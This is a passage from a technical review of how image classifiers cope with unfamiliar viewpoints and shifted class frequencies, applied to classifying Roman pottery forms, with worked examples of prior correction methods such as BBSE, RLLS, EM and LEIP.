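where the highest and lowest are taken over the viewpoints of the preferred category. The specialisation score is √(S·I). A neuron with A = 0.9 and B = 0.1 that varies only between 0.8 and 1 as the object turns has S = 0.8 and I = 0.8, so it scores 0.8. If another neuron responds fully to a cup from the side and not at all to the same cup from above, I is 0 and so is the score, however selective the neuron is. The median score rose together with accuracy on new combinations. This fits the idea that varied views push a network towards features that survive a turn, although a correlation can't prove it.

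In the same experiments, a single network that learned both category and viewing direction did much worse on new combinations of the two than two separate networks, and doubling its width didn't help. This held for five CNN designs, including Inception v3. A pottery classifier that only names the type already has the advantage of a separate network, but training it to report the camera angle as well could remove that advantage.

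Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, varied the range of angles instead of the combinations. They made four sets of images. For each set, they rendered each of 1,544 computer models of objects in 32 categories 30 times in each of four virtual scenes, producing about 185,000 images. In the first set the camera stayed in one place, in the second and third it could move over about 12% and 36% of the full range of angles, and in the last it could go anywhere. They then trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small CNN, from scratch on each set.

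The network trained on a single viewpoint correctly labelled 99.3% of new images from that viewpoint but only 15.6% of images from viewpoints absent from its training, a robustness gap of almost 84 points. Training on the two wider ranges of viewpoints raised accuracy on unfamiliar viewpoints to 28.9% and 62.2%. The network trained on all viewpoints reached about 90 to 93%, but this score is not comparable with the others because no viewpoint was unfamiliar to that network. On images from familiar viewpoints, it was only about six points less accurate than the network trained on a single viewpoint.

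The number of images exactly matches what rendering all 1,544 objects would produce, so the test images almost certainly show objects from the training set. Even with familiar objects, the fixed-view network failed five times out of six when the angle was new. Pots it had not been trained on should be even harder to classify from a new angle.

Luo and Müller also conclude that training on varied viewpoints protects against blur, noise and similar corruptions, but their figures support this only for unfamiliar viewpoints. On mildly corrupted images from the viewpoint it was trained on, the fixed-view network got 62.7% right, against 37.1% for the network trained on all angles. On other viewpoints, the fixed-view network got 7.6% right and the other network 34.4%. If a museum always photographs its pots from one angle, training on that angle alone could well be the better choice.

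### How much robustness large-scale pre-training brings

Classifiers for small datasets usually rely on pre-trained networks, so it matters how well these networks already handle unusual views. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on rendered images of 17 objects, including an airliner, a park bench and a shopping cart. They rotated each object around one axis at a time and placed it on three backgrounds. To make sure the objects themselves were easy, they chose only those that a standard ResNet-50 recognised in more than 90% of images within 10 degrees of upright.

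Every network did worse on the unusual poses, with accuracy falling by 14.5% to 45.5% (29.5% on average). The drop was largest when the object had turned by 90 degrees in depth. The choice between CNNs and transformers, the training objective and most kinds of augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) made little difference. The size of the training set mattered most. The best network was EfficientNet-L2, a CNN trained on 300 million images with a method called Noisy Student. But data alone was not enough, because a much smaller network trained the same way on the same images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer images. Networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures also did not beat EfficientNet-L2.

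Abbas and Deny also found that Noisy Student networks, which had trained on rotated and sheared images, were very robust when the whole test image was rotated. They were not fully robust to objects rotated in depth, or even to objects rotated in the image plane while the background stayed upright. In that last case, the mismatch between object and background seems to have caused some of the best networks' errors, since their accuracy rose when the researchers removed the natural backgrounds.

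Combining changes lowers accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around all three axes and also changed their size, the best network's accuracy fell to 75%. Accuracy after both changes was close to the product of the accuracies for rotation alone and size alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time after each change separately would be right about 64% of the time after both.

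These results come from 27,540 rendered images of only 17 objects, so the exact figures could change a lot with other objects. The poses are also extreme. On real videos, filmed by people walking around everyday objects, the average drop was only 5.2%, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well as on ordinary photographs. People filming this way don't show objects from underneath. For a pottery collection, the videos are therefore probably a good guide to results on pots on a shelf, while the rendered images are probably a better guide for pots standing on their rims.

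Abbas and Deny examined individual mistakes and found both of the problems that might affect the pots. The best network confused a hammerhead shark with other sharks when the view hid its head, as a person would. It also made mistakes that a person would not, such as taking a cannon for a harp or a guillotine.

Testing people on the same images can show how often a change of viewpoint removes the information needed to recognize an object. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 people on 51 rendered objects. Each question offered two labels, so guessing would give 50%. With unlimited time, people were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects, about the same as on upright ones. The accuracy of five leading image classifiers fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. The rotated images evidently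 still contained enough information for people to choose between two labels, but the networks failed to use it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks. The researchers picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network had misclassified them, and neural networks tend to make the same mistakes. On the rotated images that this other network had classified correctly, the five classifiers averaged 80%, still far below human accuracy.

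How far the networks share mistakes is measurable. If two classifiers have accuracies p and q and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the images. For two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, c is 58%. The error consistency is (observed share − c) / (1 − c), which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones. Ollikka and colleagues found that the five networks were much more consistent with each other than with people. Combining several networks is therefore unlikely to repair many errors on unusual views.

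People needed time to recognize rotated objects well. Their accuracy was 69.8%, close to that of the networks, when a flickering pattern replaced the image after 40 milliseconds, and 88.4% when they had 150 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues think that the brain does additional processing for unusual views, whereas an ordinary image classifier performs the same steps for every image.

They also tested models that accept both images and text. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 97.7% of the rotated objects correctly, practically the same as people. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 84.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. Later models have replaced these 2024 ones, so the ranking is only of historical interest. Still, Gemini's result shows that a general model could already handle such poses without special training for the test. It may have learned from different data or benefited from receiving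 the two labels along with the image.

More recently, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo et al., 2025) tested seven foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data for many later uses. All seven were vision transformers, tested without further training. The task was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each object.

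The researchers used real photographs from 15 categories, such as sofas, sinks and toy cats, and sorted them by how far the camera had moved from its first position, from 0 to 90 degrees. Each network turned image patches into embeddings. A memory stored the embeddings from some angles with their correct labels. For each patch from another angle, the program found the 30 most similar patches in the memory and combined their labels to make a prediction. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect.

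| Network | Memory with 4 angles | Memory with 1 angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| DINO | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| TIPS | 0.67 | 0.46 |

With four angles in the memory, no test image was more than 15 degrees from a stored view, but with one angle the distance went up to 90 degrees. DINOv3 and DINOv2 lost less than 0.04, while TIPS lost about 0.2. The DINO networks learned to produce similar embeddings for altered versions of the same picture, and Lilova and colleagues think this may make the features more stable when the camera moves. For all seven networks, the decline was steepest at the smallest changes of angle and then levelled off.

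Segmentation scores can't be converted into classification accuracy, and the angles tested don't include upside-down objects. But a museum might use such a network in a similar way, with a small set of labelled photographs and no training. On this evidence, DINOv3 would be a sensible first choice for a collection with few views of each object.

### Adding views to the training set

The simplest remedy is to photograph the training objects from the angles that people will later use. This requires access to the original objects, but no new ones. More varied views clearly helped in the Biased-Cars experiment, which is close to a test on a small dataset because it has only one car model per class. However, it tested the same five cars from new directions, so it doesn't measure how much varied views help with new objects. The results of Madan and colleagues suggest spreading a fixed number of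 photographs over more angles, even if accuracy on side views then drops slightly.

Rotated copies of existing photographs require no new photography, and they are accurate for overhead views of pots. Seen from directly above, turning a pot on its base has the same effect as rotating the photograph, apart from the lighting. But rotated copies add no information about the pot's profile. Averaging a network's predictions over rotated copies, as plankton researchers have done, does not add this information either.

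Renderings can show an object from any angle if there is a three-dimensional model of it. The scanned profile drawings provide a model for each type of pot, and Núñez Jareño and colleagues tested this approach with their small dataset. They did not separate the benefit of more viewpoints from the benefit of more pots, so the only known effect on robustness to viewpoint is that the gain was equal across views.

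Adversarial viewpoint training goes further and searches for the angles that the network finds hardest. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, first turned pictures of each object into a neural radiance field, a small network that outputs the colour and density at any point in space and can therefore render the object from new angles. The training then solves

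min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of [ E(L) + λH(pᵢ) ].

W stands for the classifier's weights and L for its cross-entropy on object i. The distribution pᵢ covers six camera settings, three for rotation and three for position. H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and λ is a small constant.

In practice the two parts alternate:

1. For an object, the program renders views from a mixture of 15 bell-shaped distributions over the camera settings and shifts the mixture towards settings with a high cross-entropy. The entropy term stops it from settling on a single bad angle.
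2. It draws views from the resulting distributions. Half of the time it borrows the distribution of another object in the same class, because the difficult angles for one sofa are usually difficult for other sofas too.
3. It adds the renderings to ordinary ImageNet photographs, one for every 32, and adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the mixture.
4. It updates the distributions for some of the objects, since the classifier has changed, and repeats.

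The researchers built 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes, and kept one in ten for validation. They compared the method with two simpler ones, one that adds renderings from the usual angles and one that adds renderings from random angles. Accuracy on the difficult viewpoints was as follows.

| Added renderings | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
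| Usual angles | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random angles | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Difficult angles | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Random angles, which need no search, provided about half of the gain for ResNet-50 and about 70% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

The test favours the full method because the search that produced the training views also chose the test views. Gains for ResNet-50 on independent datasets were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 64.7 to 66.0% on CO3D, the real videos that Abbas and Deny had used, and from 35.9 to 37.4% on ObjectNet, which contains household objects in odd positions. The largest gain on another group's dataset was on MIRO, which has only 120 objects, where accuracy rose from 57.4 to 65.9%.

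The test used only nine training objects per class, but the classifier also had all the ImageNet photographs of those classes, and no such supply would be available for a collection of pots. The method also needs many pictures of each object with known camera positions. Ruan and colleagues took theirs only from the upper hemisphere, so the method as they used it would not prepare a network for the underside of a pot. Random renderings are a better starting point for a small collection.

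### Turning the object back before classifying it

Another approach, canonicalisation, leaves the classifier unchanged and converts each test image to a standard form, such as an upright view, before classifying it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, generate many versions of an image and choose the most typical one. They rely on what they call photographer's bias: people mostly photograph objects upright and in good light, so models trained on internet pictures treat such views as typical.

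For viewpoints, the procedure starts with TRELLIS, a generator that builds a three-dimensional object from a single picture. The program renders this object from all around at intervals of 30 degrees and gives every rendering x an energy,

E(x) = γ₁ E_CLIP(x) + γ₂ E_diff(x),

where lower values mean a more typical image, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each part. The first part uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text label. It is low when one label matches much better than the average label. The second part uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to the rendering and measures how badly the generator predicts that noise, which it does best for familiar kinds of image. The rendering with the lowest energy then goes to the classifier.

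On a large collection of computer models, this raised accuracy on the worst viewpoints from 12% to 62%. On frames from the CO3D videos, the gain was 43.8% or 26.8%, depending on how the researchers selected the frames. Both results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. The researchers ranked the viewpoints by the probability the classifier gave the correct class, and they selected video frames where that probability was below 0.3 or 0.5. If a frame was chosen because the classifier failed on it, almost any other view of the object will look like an improvement.

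Canonicalisation had little advantage over training on rotated copies for simple rotations of the picture. A small CNN reached 72% with rotated copies, 72.1% with canonicalisation and 73.2% with both. The method is more interesting for rotation in depth, because such copies cannot be made from the picture alone.

Canonicalisation needs no training data, which is an advantage with a small dataset, but the viewpoint experiments used common categories that CLIP can recognise by name. CLIP probably can't distinguish a Dr35 from a Dr36. A museum could replace CLIP's scores with those of the fine-tuned pottery classifier, but that would need testing. A larger problem is that the generator has to invent whatever the photograph doesn't show. Given a photograph of a bowl from above, TRELLIS would produce a plausible side view, but many profiles fit the same circular outline, and its choice would depend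 on its training data rather than on the pot. Canonicalisation can therefore help when a view is unfamiliar, as with an upside-down pot, but not when the view hides the features that separate two classes. It is also slow, because the program has to render and score dozens of images for each photograph.

### Learning what a turn does to the features

A network is equivariant to a change in the image if that change always alters the network's internal features in a predictable way. In symbols, f(Tx) = φ f(x), where x is the image, T is the change, f is the part of the network that computes the features, and φ is an operation on those features. If φ is known, the network can undo the change and classify the object as if it had never turned. Engineers can build in equivariance to rotations of the picture because they know exactly what T does to the pixels. They can't do this for rotation in depth,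 because the new image depends on parts of the object that the original doesn't show.

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) let the network learn φ from examples instead. They used handwritten digits on a random checkerboard, rotated in steps of 36 degrees, and trained only on the five positions within 72 degrees of upright. For each digit, they computed 70 features for each of two rotated copies, then applied the inverse of φ, a 70 by 70 matrix, once for every step of rotation. Training jointly reduced the cross-entropy, the distance between the two results (which should be equal once the rotations are undone), and a term that makes φ return the features to their starting values after enough repetitions.

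Because φ stands for one step of rotation, applying it more times can describe rotations that never occurred in training. At test time the rotation is unknown, so the program tries all ten, compares the results with stored features of digits whose rotation is known, and keeps the closest match. At the five untrained rotations, an otherwise similar network without φ classified 25 to 32% of digits correctly. With the learned φ, accuracy was about 86 to 87%, rising to about 95 to 96% when the researchers supplied the correct rotation. Most of the remaining error therefore came from choosing the wrong rotation.

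This is a striking gain from a limited range of views, but the test differed greatly from recognising pots. Training used tens of thousands of digits, and all the rotations were in the plane of the picture. Accuracy also depended on the number of stored examples. In a separate comparison, averaged over all rotations, it was 76% with 100 stored digits and 89% with 5,000. For objects that turn in depth, Dinh and Deny do not know how many layers the network would need before a single φ could describe a turn, and they write that no one has yet shown such methods to work on large, complex datasets outside the range of training. The data would be fairly easy to collect, because the method only needs pairs of photographs a known number of steps apart, which a turntable can provide. For a wheel-made pot, the turntable would have to tip the pot over, because spinning it on its base barely changes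 the picture.

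## Changes in how often each class appears

When a museum acquires a collection made up mostly of one class of object, its classifier receives a different mix of classes. If each class still looks as it did in training, this is pure label shift. It is easier to analyse than a change of viewpoint, which changes how the objects look in the photographs.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

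Under pure label shift the recall of each class stays the same, because it depends only on what photographs of that class look like. Write r(y) for the recall of class y and q(y) for its share of the images in use. Then

accuracy = Σ q(y) r(y).

Accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by the new class frequencies, so it always lies between the lowest recall and the highest. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the worst possible batch contains only the class with the lowest recall.

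Inception v3 had the following recalls in the pottery study, averaged over the 20 partitions. The last column is for the best of the three sets of synthetic pots.

| Class | Pots in the collection | Recall, ImageNet only | Recall, synthetic pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr18 | 51 | 63% | 81% |
| Dr24–25 | 8 | 76% | 80% |
| Dr27 | 28 | 74% | 87% |
| Dr29 | 18 | 74% | 81% |
| Dr33 | 13 | 89% | 95% |
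| Dr35 | 12 | 67% | 80% |
| Dr36 | 15 | 60% | 72% |
| Dr37 | 9 | 68% | 82% |
| Dr38 | 8 | 76% | 79% |

Accuracy in the last column averages 82%, whether the classes are weighted equally or by their number of pots. It would be 72% on a collection containing only Dr36 and 95% on one containing only Dr33. When the network is pretrained only on ImageNet, accuracy is 72% with equal class shares and 70% with the museum's class shares.

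A shift in class frequency lowers accuracy when the classes that become more common have low recall. Dr18 grows from 11% of the total under equal shares to 31% in the museum, by far the largest increase of any class. After synthetic pre-training, its recall is close to the average, so the extra weight hardly affects accuracy. With ImageNet weights, its recall is nine points below average, and it accounts for 1.8 of the 2.1 points of accuracy lost. For all four architectures and all four kinds of pre-training, average accuracy differed by at most 2.1 points between the two weightings.

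Núñez Jareño and colleagues calculated both figures from the same predicted labels, changing only how much each test photograph counted towards the score. They did not adapt any classifier to the museum's class frequencies. Their results therefore show that an unadapted classifier performs well on this particular mix of classes, but not how much adapting it would improve the score.

Accuracy can also stay stable while the reliability of individual labels changes greatly. According to the confusion matrix for the model with synthetic pre-training, the label "Dr24–25" is correct 82% of the time if all classes are equally common, but only 67% of the time at the museum's frequencies, because more photographs of other forms then get this label by mistake. For "Dr18", the figure rises from 84% to 95%. With ImageNet weights only, the label "Dr36" would be correct 46% of the time in the museum, and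 37% of the photographs with that label would show a Dr18.

### Correcting for known frequencies

If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Write p for probabilities under the training conditions and q for those in use. Then

P(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y).

The two expressions are equal because label shift leaves P(x|y) unchanged. Solving for q(y|x) gives p(y|x) times q(y)/p(y), times a factor p(x)/q(x) that is the same for every class. Dividing by the sum over the classes removes that factor:

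q(y|x) = [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|x) / Σⱼ [q(j)/p(j)] p(j|x).

When class frequencies change, one can adjust the network's predictions without retraining it. One multiplies each class's posterior probability by the ratio of its new prior to its training prior, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a network trained on equal shares of each class gives a photograph a 55% probability of being Dr35 and 45% of being Dr36. The museum has 12 Dr35 pots and 15 Dr36 pots. Multiplying each probability by the number of pots gives 0.55 × 12 = 6.6 and 0.45 × 15 = 6.75. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 49.4% and 50.6%, so the answer changes to Dr36. A larger imbalance can change a much more confident answer. The museum has 51 Dr18 pots and only 8 Dr24–25 pots, so even a photograph given 85% for Dr24–25 and 15% for Dr18 is reclassified as Dr18. This is the right decision only if, when the classes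 are equally common, answers given a probability of 85% are correct 85% of the time.

The training prior in the formula is each class's share of the training photographs, which can differ from its share of the objects. In the pottery study, each class had the same number of training pots, but the number of training photographs varied between classes. The prior should therefore be calculated from the photograph counts, unless the photographs are weighted during training to compensate.

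Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, tested the correction on three sets of medical records. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. The last two columns below use class frequencies estimated from the unlabelled test cases by methods explained in the next two subsections.

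| Dataset | No correction | True frequencies | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 79.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

Gains of eleven points on two of the datasets are impressive for a correction that needs almost no computation. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Latinne et al., 2001), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a 5.8% increase in the classification rate for a simple logistic regression used to label maps from remote-sensing data.

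Zhang and colleagues saw much less improvement with deep networks on standard image datasets. Accuracy rose slightly under the most extreme shifts and did not change significantly under milder ones. This is probably because the correction can only change an answer when the class probabilities are already fairly close. The diabetes and liver networks were wrong on about a third of cases and presumably gave close probabilities on many more, while a good image classifier gives one class a high probability for most images. If so, a pottery network with 70% accuracy has more to gain from the correction than one with 82%.

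In the tests with extreme shifts, the correction also significantly lowered the average recall over all classes, because the corrected classifier assigned fewer images to the rare classes. This is expected, since the formula is designed to maximize the number of correct answers overall. The uncorrected classifier may be better for a curator who wants to find the few Dr38 pots in a large delivery.

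### Estimating the frequencies from predicted labels

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies, and one has to estimate them from unlabelled images. Simply counting the classifier's answers gives a biased result, because some of the answers are wrong. Take an invented example with two classes. The classifier recognises 88.9% of the first class and mislabels 13.25% of the second class as the first. If the first class has the share s, the share of images that the classifier assigns to it is

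0.889 s + 0.1325 (1 − s).

If this comes to 28.4% in some batch, then the true share is s = (0.284 − 0.1325) / (0.889 − 0.1325) = 0.20, or 20%. Plain counting would have overstated the share by more than 40% of its true value.

With more classes there is one such equation for each predicted label:

q(predicted i) = Σⱼ P(predicted i | true j) q(j).

The left side comes from counting the classifier's answers on the new images, and the rates on the right come from a confusion matrix measured on labelled images. Solving the equations means inverting this matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, named this method black box shift estimation (BBSE) because it works with any classifier, even an inaccurate or badly calibrated one. It requires pure label shift, so its estimates are wrong if the new pots are also more damaged and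 the mislabelling rates change. Every class in the new images must also occur in the training data, and the matrix must be invertible. The average pottery matrix is invertible because recall is above 50% in every class, which is enough to guarantee it.

The main difficulty with a small collection is measuring the matrix, because the mislabelling rates have to come from objects that the network did not train on, and there are few of these. If the rate of 13.25% in the example were by chance measured as 25% on the validation set, the same batch would give (0.284 − 0.25) / (0.889 − 0.25) = 0.053, and the estimated share would drop from 20% to 5%. A measured rate of 30% would make the estimate negative.

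Such an error is easy to make because each pottery partition had two validation pots per class, with about 66 photographs between them. If the photographs were independent, the standard error of a rate of 13.25% would be about 4 points. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, it would be about 17 points, and a rate of 25% would not be unusual.

Bad estimates of class frequency can do little damage to overall accuracy. Suppose the two classes were equally common in training. With the true share of 20%, the correction assigns a photograph to the rare class only if the network gave that class a probability above 80%. With the mistaken share of 5%, the threshold rises to about 95%. Assume also that the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. The uncorrected classifier then labels 87% of the batch correctly, compared with 91% after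 the proper correction and 89% after the mistaken one. But recall for the rare class falls from 89% to about 73% with the proper correction and to about 50% with the mistaken one. The mistaken estimate is therefore tolerable for labelling the batch as a whole, but unsuitable for finding the rare class or reporting how common it is.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the error of their estimates. Let w be the list of ratios q(y)/p(y), n the number of labelled validation images, m the number of unlabelled images and k the number of classes. With high probability, the squared error in w is at most

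(C/σ²) [ ‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m ].

C is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart at all, σ is 0. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the rarest class's share of the labelled data. This is one reason to train on equal numbers from each class when the future mix is unknown, as the pottery study did.

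The bound applies only if the number of labelled images, n, is greater than 80 log(n)/σ². For a perfect classifier and nine equally common classes, this means about 72,500 images. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so BBSE can work with far fewer, though the theory doesn't guarantee that it will work with 18 validation pots.

Lipton and colleagues make no correction if σ is below a chosen threshold, and they set negative ratios to zero. They then retrain the classifier, weighting each training image by the ratio for its class. In their experiments, they trained the first classifier on half of the labelled data and measured its confusion matrix on the other half. They warn that this procedure does worse than no correction when the dataset is extremely small. Retraining with weights also suits deep networks poorly because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the effect of the weights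 fades as training goes on. Adjusting the probabilities is the better choice for a network that has already been fine-tuned.

Regularised learning under label shifts (RLLS) is a more cautious version of BBSE. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, observe that the inverse of a matrix measured on few images can be arbitrarily far from the truth. They work with θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if nothing has changed, and choose the θ that minimises

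‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖.

C is now the measured confusion matrix, and b is the difference between the shares of predicted labels on the new images and on the labelled ones. The first term gets smaller as θ better accounts for that difference. The second term pulls θ towards zero, more strongly when Δ is large, and Δ grows with the uncertainty in C. The final ratios are 1 + λθ, where λ lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction).

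Their theory also gives a rule for choosing between the two extremes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, one should correct only if the number of unlabelled images is at least

1 / [θmax² (σ − 1/√n)²],

where θmax is the largest shift one wants to guard against. Large shifts and accurate classifiers therefore justify a correction sooner. The rule makes sense only if 1/√n is smaller than σ. With nine equally common classes, even a perfect classifier would need more than 81 independent labelled images. The 18 validation pots of a pottery partition have about 600 photographs, but these are worth only about 35 independent ones if the intraclass correlation is 0.5. By this rule, a network with so few validation pots should stay uncorrected.

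Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested RLLS on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). With few unlabelled images, a partial correction improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full correction and none. This supports using an intermediate λ when the estimate is unreliable, although these datasets have thousands of distinct objects per class.

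### Estimating the frequencies from the probabilities

BBSE in its basic form uses only the predicted labels and ignores whether the network gave an answer 51% or 99%. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the full probabilities. It looks for the frequencies that make the new images most likely, and Saerens and colleagues showed that this takes only a few simple steps:

1. Take the training prior as the first guess for the new prior.
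2. Correct the posteriors of every new image with the current guess, using the formula for known frequencies.
3. Average the corrected posteriors over all the images. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

In symbols, with N new images and q⁽ˢ⁾ for the guess in round s,

q⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾(y) = (1/N) Σₖ { [q⁽ˢ⁾(y)/p(y)] p(y|xₖ) / Σⱼ [q⁽ˢ⁾(j)/p(j)] p(j|xₖ) }.

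Suppose two forms were equally common in training, and the network assigns the first form probabilities of 90%, 20%, 20% and 10% on four new photographs. The average, 35%, becomes the new guess for the first form's frequency. Correcting the original posteriors for this frequency gives 83%, 12%, 12% and 6%, which average 28%. The next round gives an average of 25%, and the guess eventually settles at about 22%.

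Each round of EM makes the new images more likely under the estimated frequencies, but Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum and miss a better solution. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) later proved that the quantity EM maximises is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

EM depends heavily on calibration. If a network assigns 99.9% probability to nearly every answer, multiplying by the ratio of priors hardly changes anything, and the estimate ends up close to a plain count of the predicted labels, including the wrong ones. Modern neural networks are often overconfident in this way. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's scores by a single number before the softmax, chosen so that the probabilities best fit the labelled validation images. Bias-corrected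 temperature scaling also adds a constant to each class's score, which can correct a tendency to favour some classes. In the 2019 study, EM with bias-corrected calibration outperformed BBSE and RLLS across diverse datasets and shifts.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM with small training sets, using artificial data for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. When they reduced the training set from 1,000 cases to 100, the average error in the networks' probabilities rose from about 0.11 to 0.20. Over all the sizes tried, EM overestimated a true share of 20% by 3.3 points on average, while the confusion-matrix method overestimated it by 6.6. Using fewer unlabelled cases, down to 100, made little difference.

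EM may have done better partly because the researchers measured the confusion matrix on the training data. A network makes fewer mistakes on those cases than on new ones, so the matrix would have understated the network's errors, and the method that relies on it would have corrected too little. Even so, the two methods' accuracies differed by only 0.3% on average. The tests also used two-class problems with independent cases. A hundred photographs of three pots are not independent, so they would give a much poorer estimate.

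### Two recent estimators

Label shift estimation with incremental prior update (LEIP), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, replaces the averaging in EM with a count that grows one image at a time. It first counts the classifier's most confident predictions to get a provisional prior. It then goes through the remaining images from most to least confident, correcting each image's posteriors with the current prior, adding its most likely label to the count, and updating the prior. Finally, it corrects the posteriors of all the images with the final prior and counts the resulting labels. Because only the top label of each image enters the count, the exact probabilities matter less than in EM.

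LEIP starts by accepting a share of answers equal to the lowest recall of any class on the validation images. Zhang and colleagues argue that nearly all of these answers should be right. But a lowest recall of 72% only guarantees that at least 72% of all the answers are right, and these need not be the most confident ones. In a small collection the lowest recall is also uncertain, because it depends on the validation objects of a single class.

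Tests of the method used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 50 random mixtures of the ten classes for each strength of shift. The table shows the average squared error of the estimated ratios q(y)/p(y) on CIFAR-10, in thousandths. All methods except plain counting used bias-corrected temperature scaling.

| Shift | Validation images | Plain counting | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1,000 | 53.2 | 7.44 | 4.97 | 3.83 |
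| Extreme | 4,000 | 49.6 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.39 |
| Mild | 1,000 | 1.41 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 2.12 |
| Mild | 4,000 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

LEIP is the best of the three corrections in every row, but plain counting beats all of them when the shift is mild and there are 1,000 validation images. Counting's bias grows with the shift, while noise in the validation set affects the corrections with or without a shift. All four estimates are far better than assuming that the class shares have not changed, which would give an error of about 89 on the same scale in the mild setting.

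The results also depend on how the original prior is estimated. For the table, Zhang and colleagues averaged the classifier's probabilities on the validation images. When they counted the validation labels instead, plain temperature scaling became the best calibration method for EM and LEIP with 1,000 validation images. Under the mild shift, the errors fell to 0.58 for EM and 0.33 for LEIP, well below the error of plain counting. On MNIST with 500 validation images, EM and LEIP did best without calibration. With few validation objects, temperature scaling is safer to start with than the bias-corrected version, because it has one adjustable number and the bias-corrected version would have ten for the nine pottery classes.

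Another way to steady the estimate is to state in advance which mixtures of classes are plausible. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, do this with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of shares. It has one parameter αⱼ per class, and the EM update becomes

new share of class j = (αⱼ − 1 + Sⱼ) / Σₖ (αₖ − 1 + Sₖ),

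where Sⱼ is the sum of the corrected posteriors for class j. The term αⱼ − 1 works like a number of imaginary images of that class. An earlier method, MAPLS, used the same αⱼ for every class, which pulls the estimate towards equal shares. Hu and Barria's method, FMAPLS, recalculates the parameters in every round and makes them proportional to the current estimate.

This makes the estimate change slowly, because most of the imaginary images repeat the previous estimate. If the method ran until the estimate stopped changing, the share of class j would be (Sⱼ − 1)/(N − k) for N images and k classes, which is close to the ordinary EM estimate when N is large. The method starts from equal shares and stops after a fixed number of rounds, so much of its benefit may come from stopping before the estimate has moved too far from equal shares.

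Hu and Barria trained networks on datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others, then tested them on a different but also very uneven mix of classes. They measured the error of the estimated prior with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(y) log[q(y)/q̂(y)], where q is the true prior and q̂ is the estimate, so a perfect estimate scores 0. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny photographs, and ImageNet-LT is an uneven version of ImageNet. In both columns, the rarest test class had about a fiftieth as many images as the most common one.

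| Method | CIFAR-100: KL divergence, accuracy | ImageNet-LT: KL divergence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.109, 68.5% | 1.584, 46.0% |
| BBSE | 0.069, 68.3% | 0.351, 50.9% |
| RLLS | 0.606, 63.0% | 0.967, 45.8% |
| MAPLS | 0.069, 68.2% | 0.229, 51.2% |
| FMAPLS | 0.053, 68.3% | 0.180, 52.8% |
| FMAPLS, one image at a time | 0.082, 68.1% | 0.224, 52.2% |

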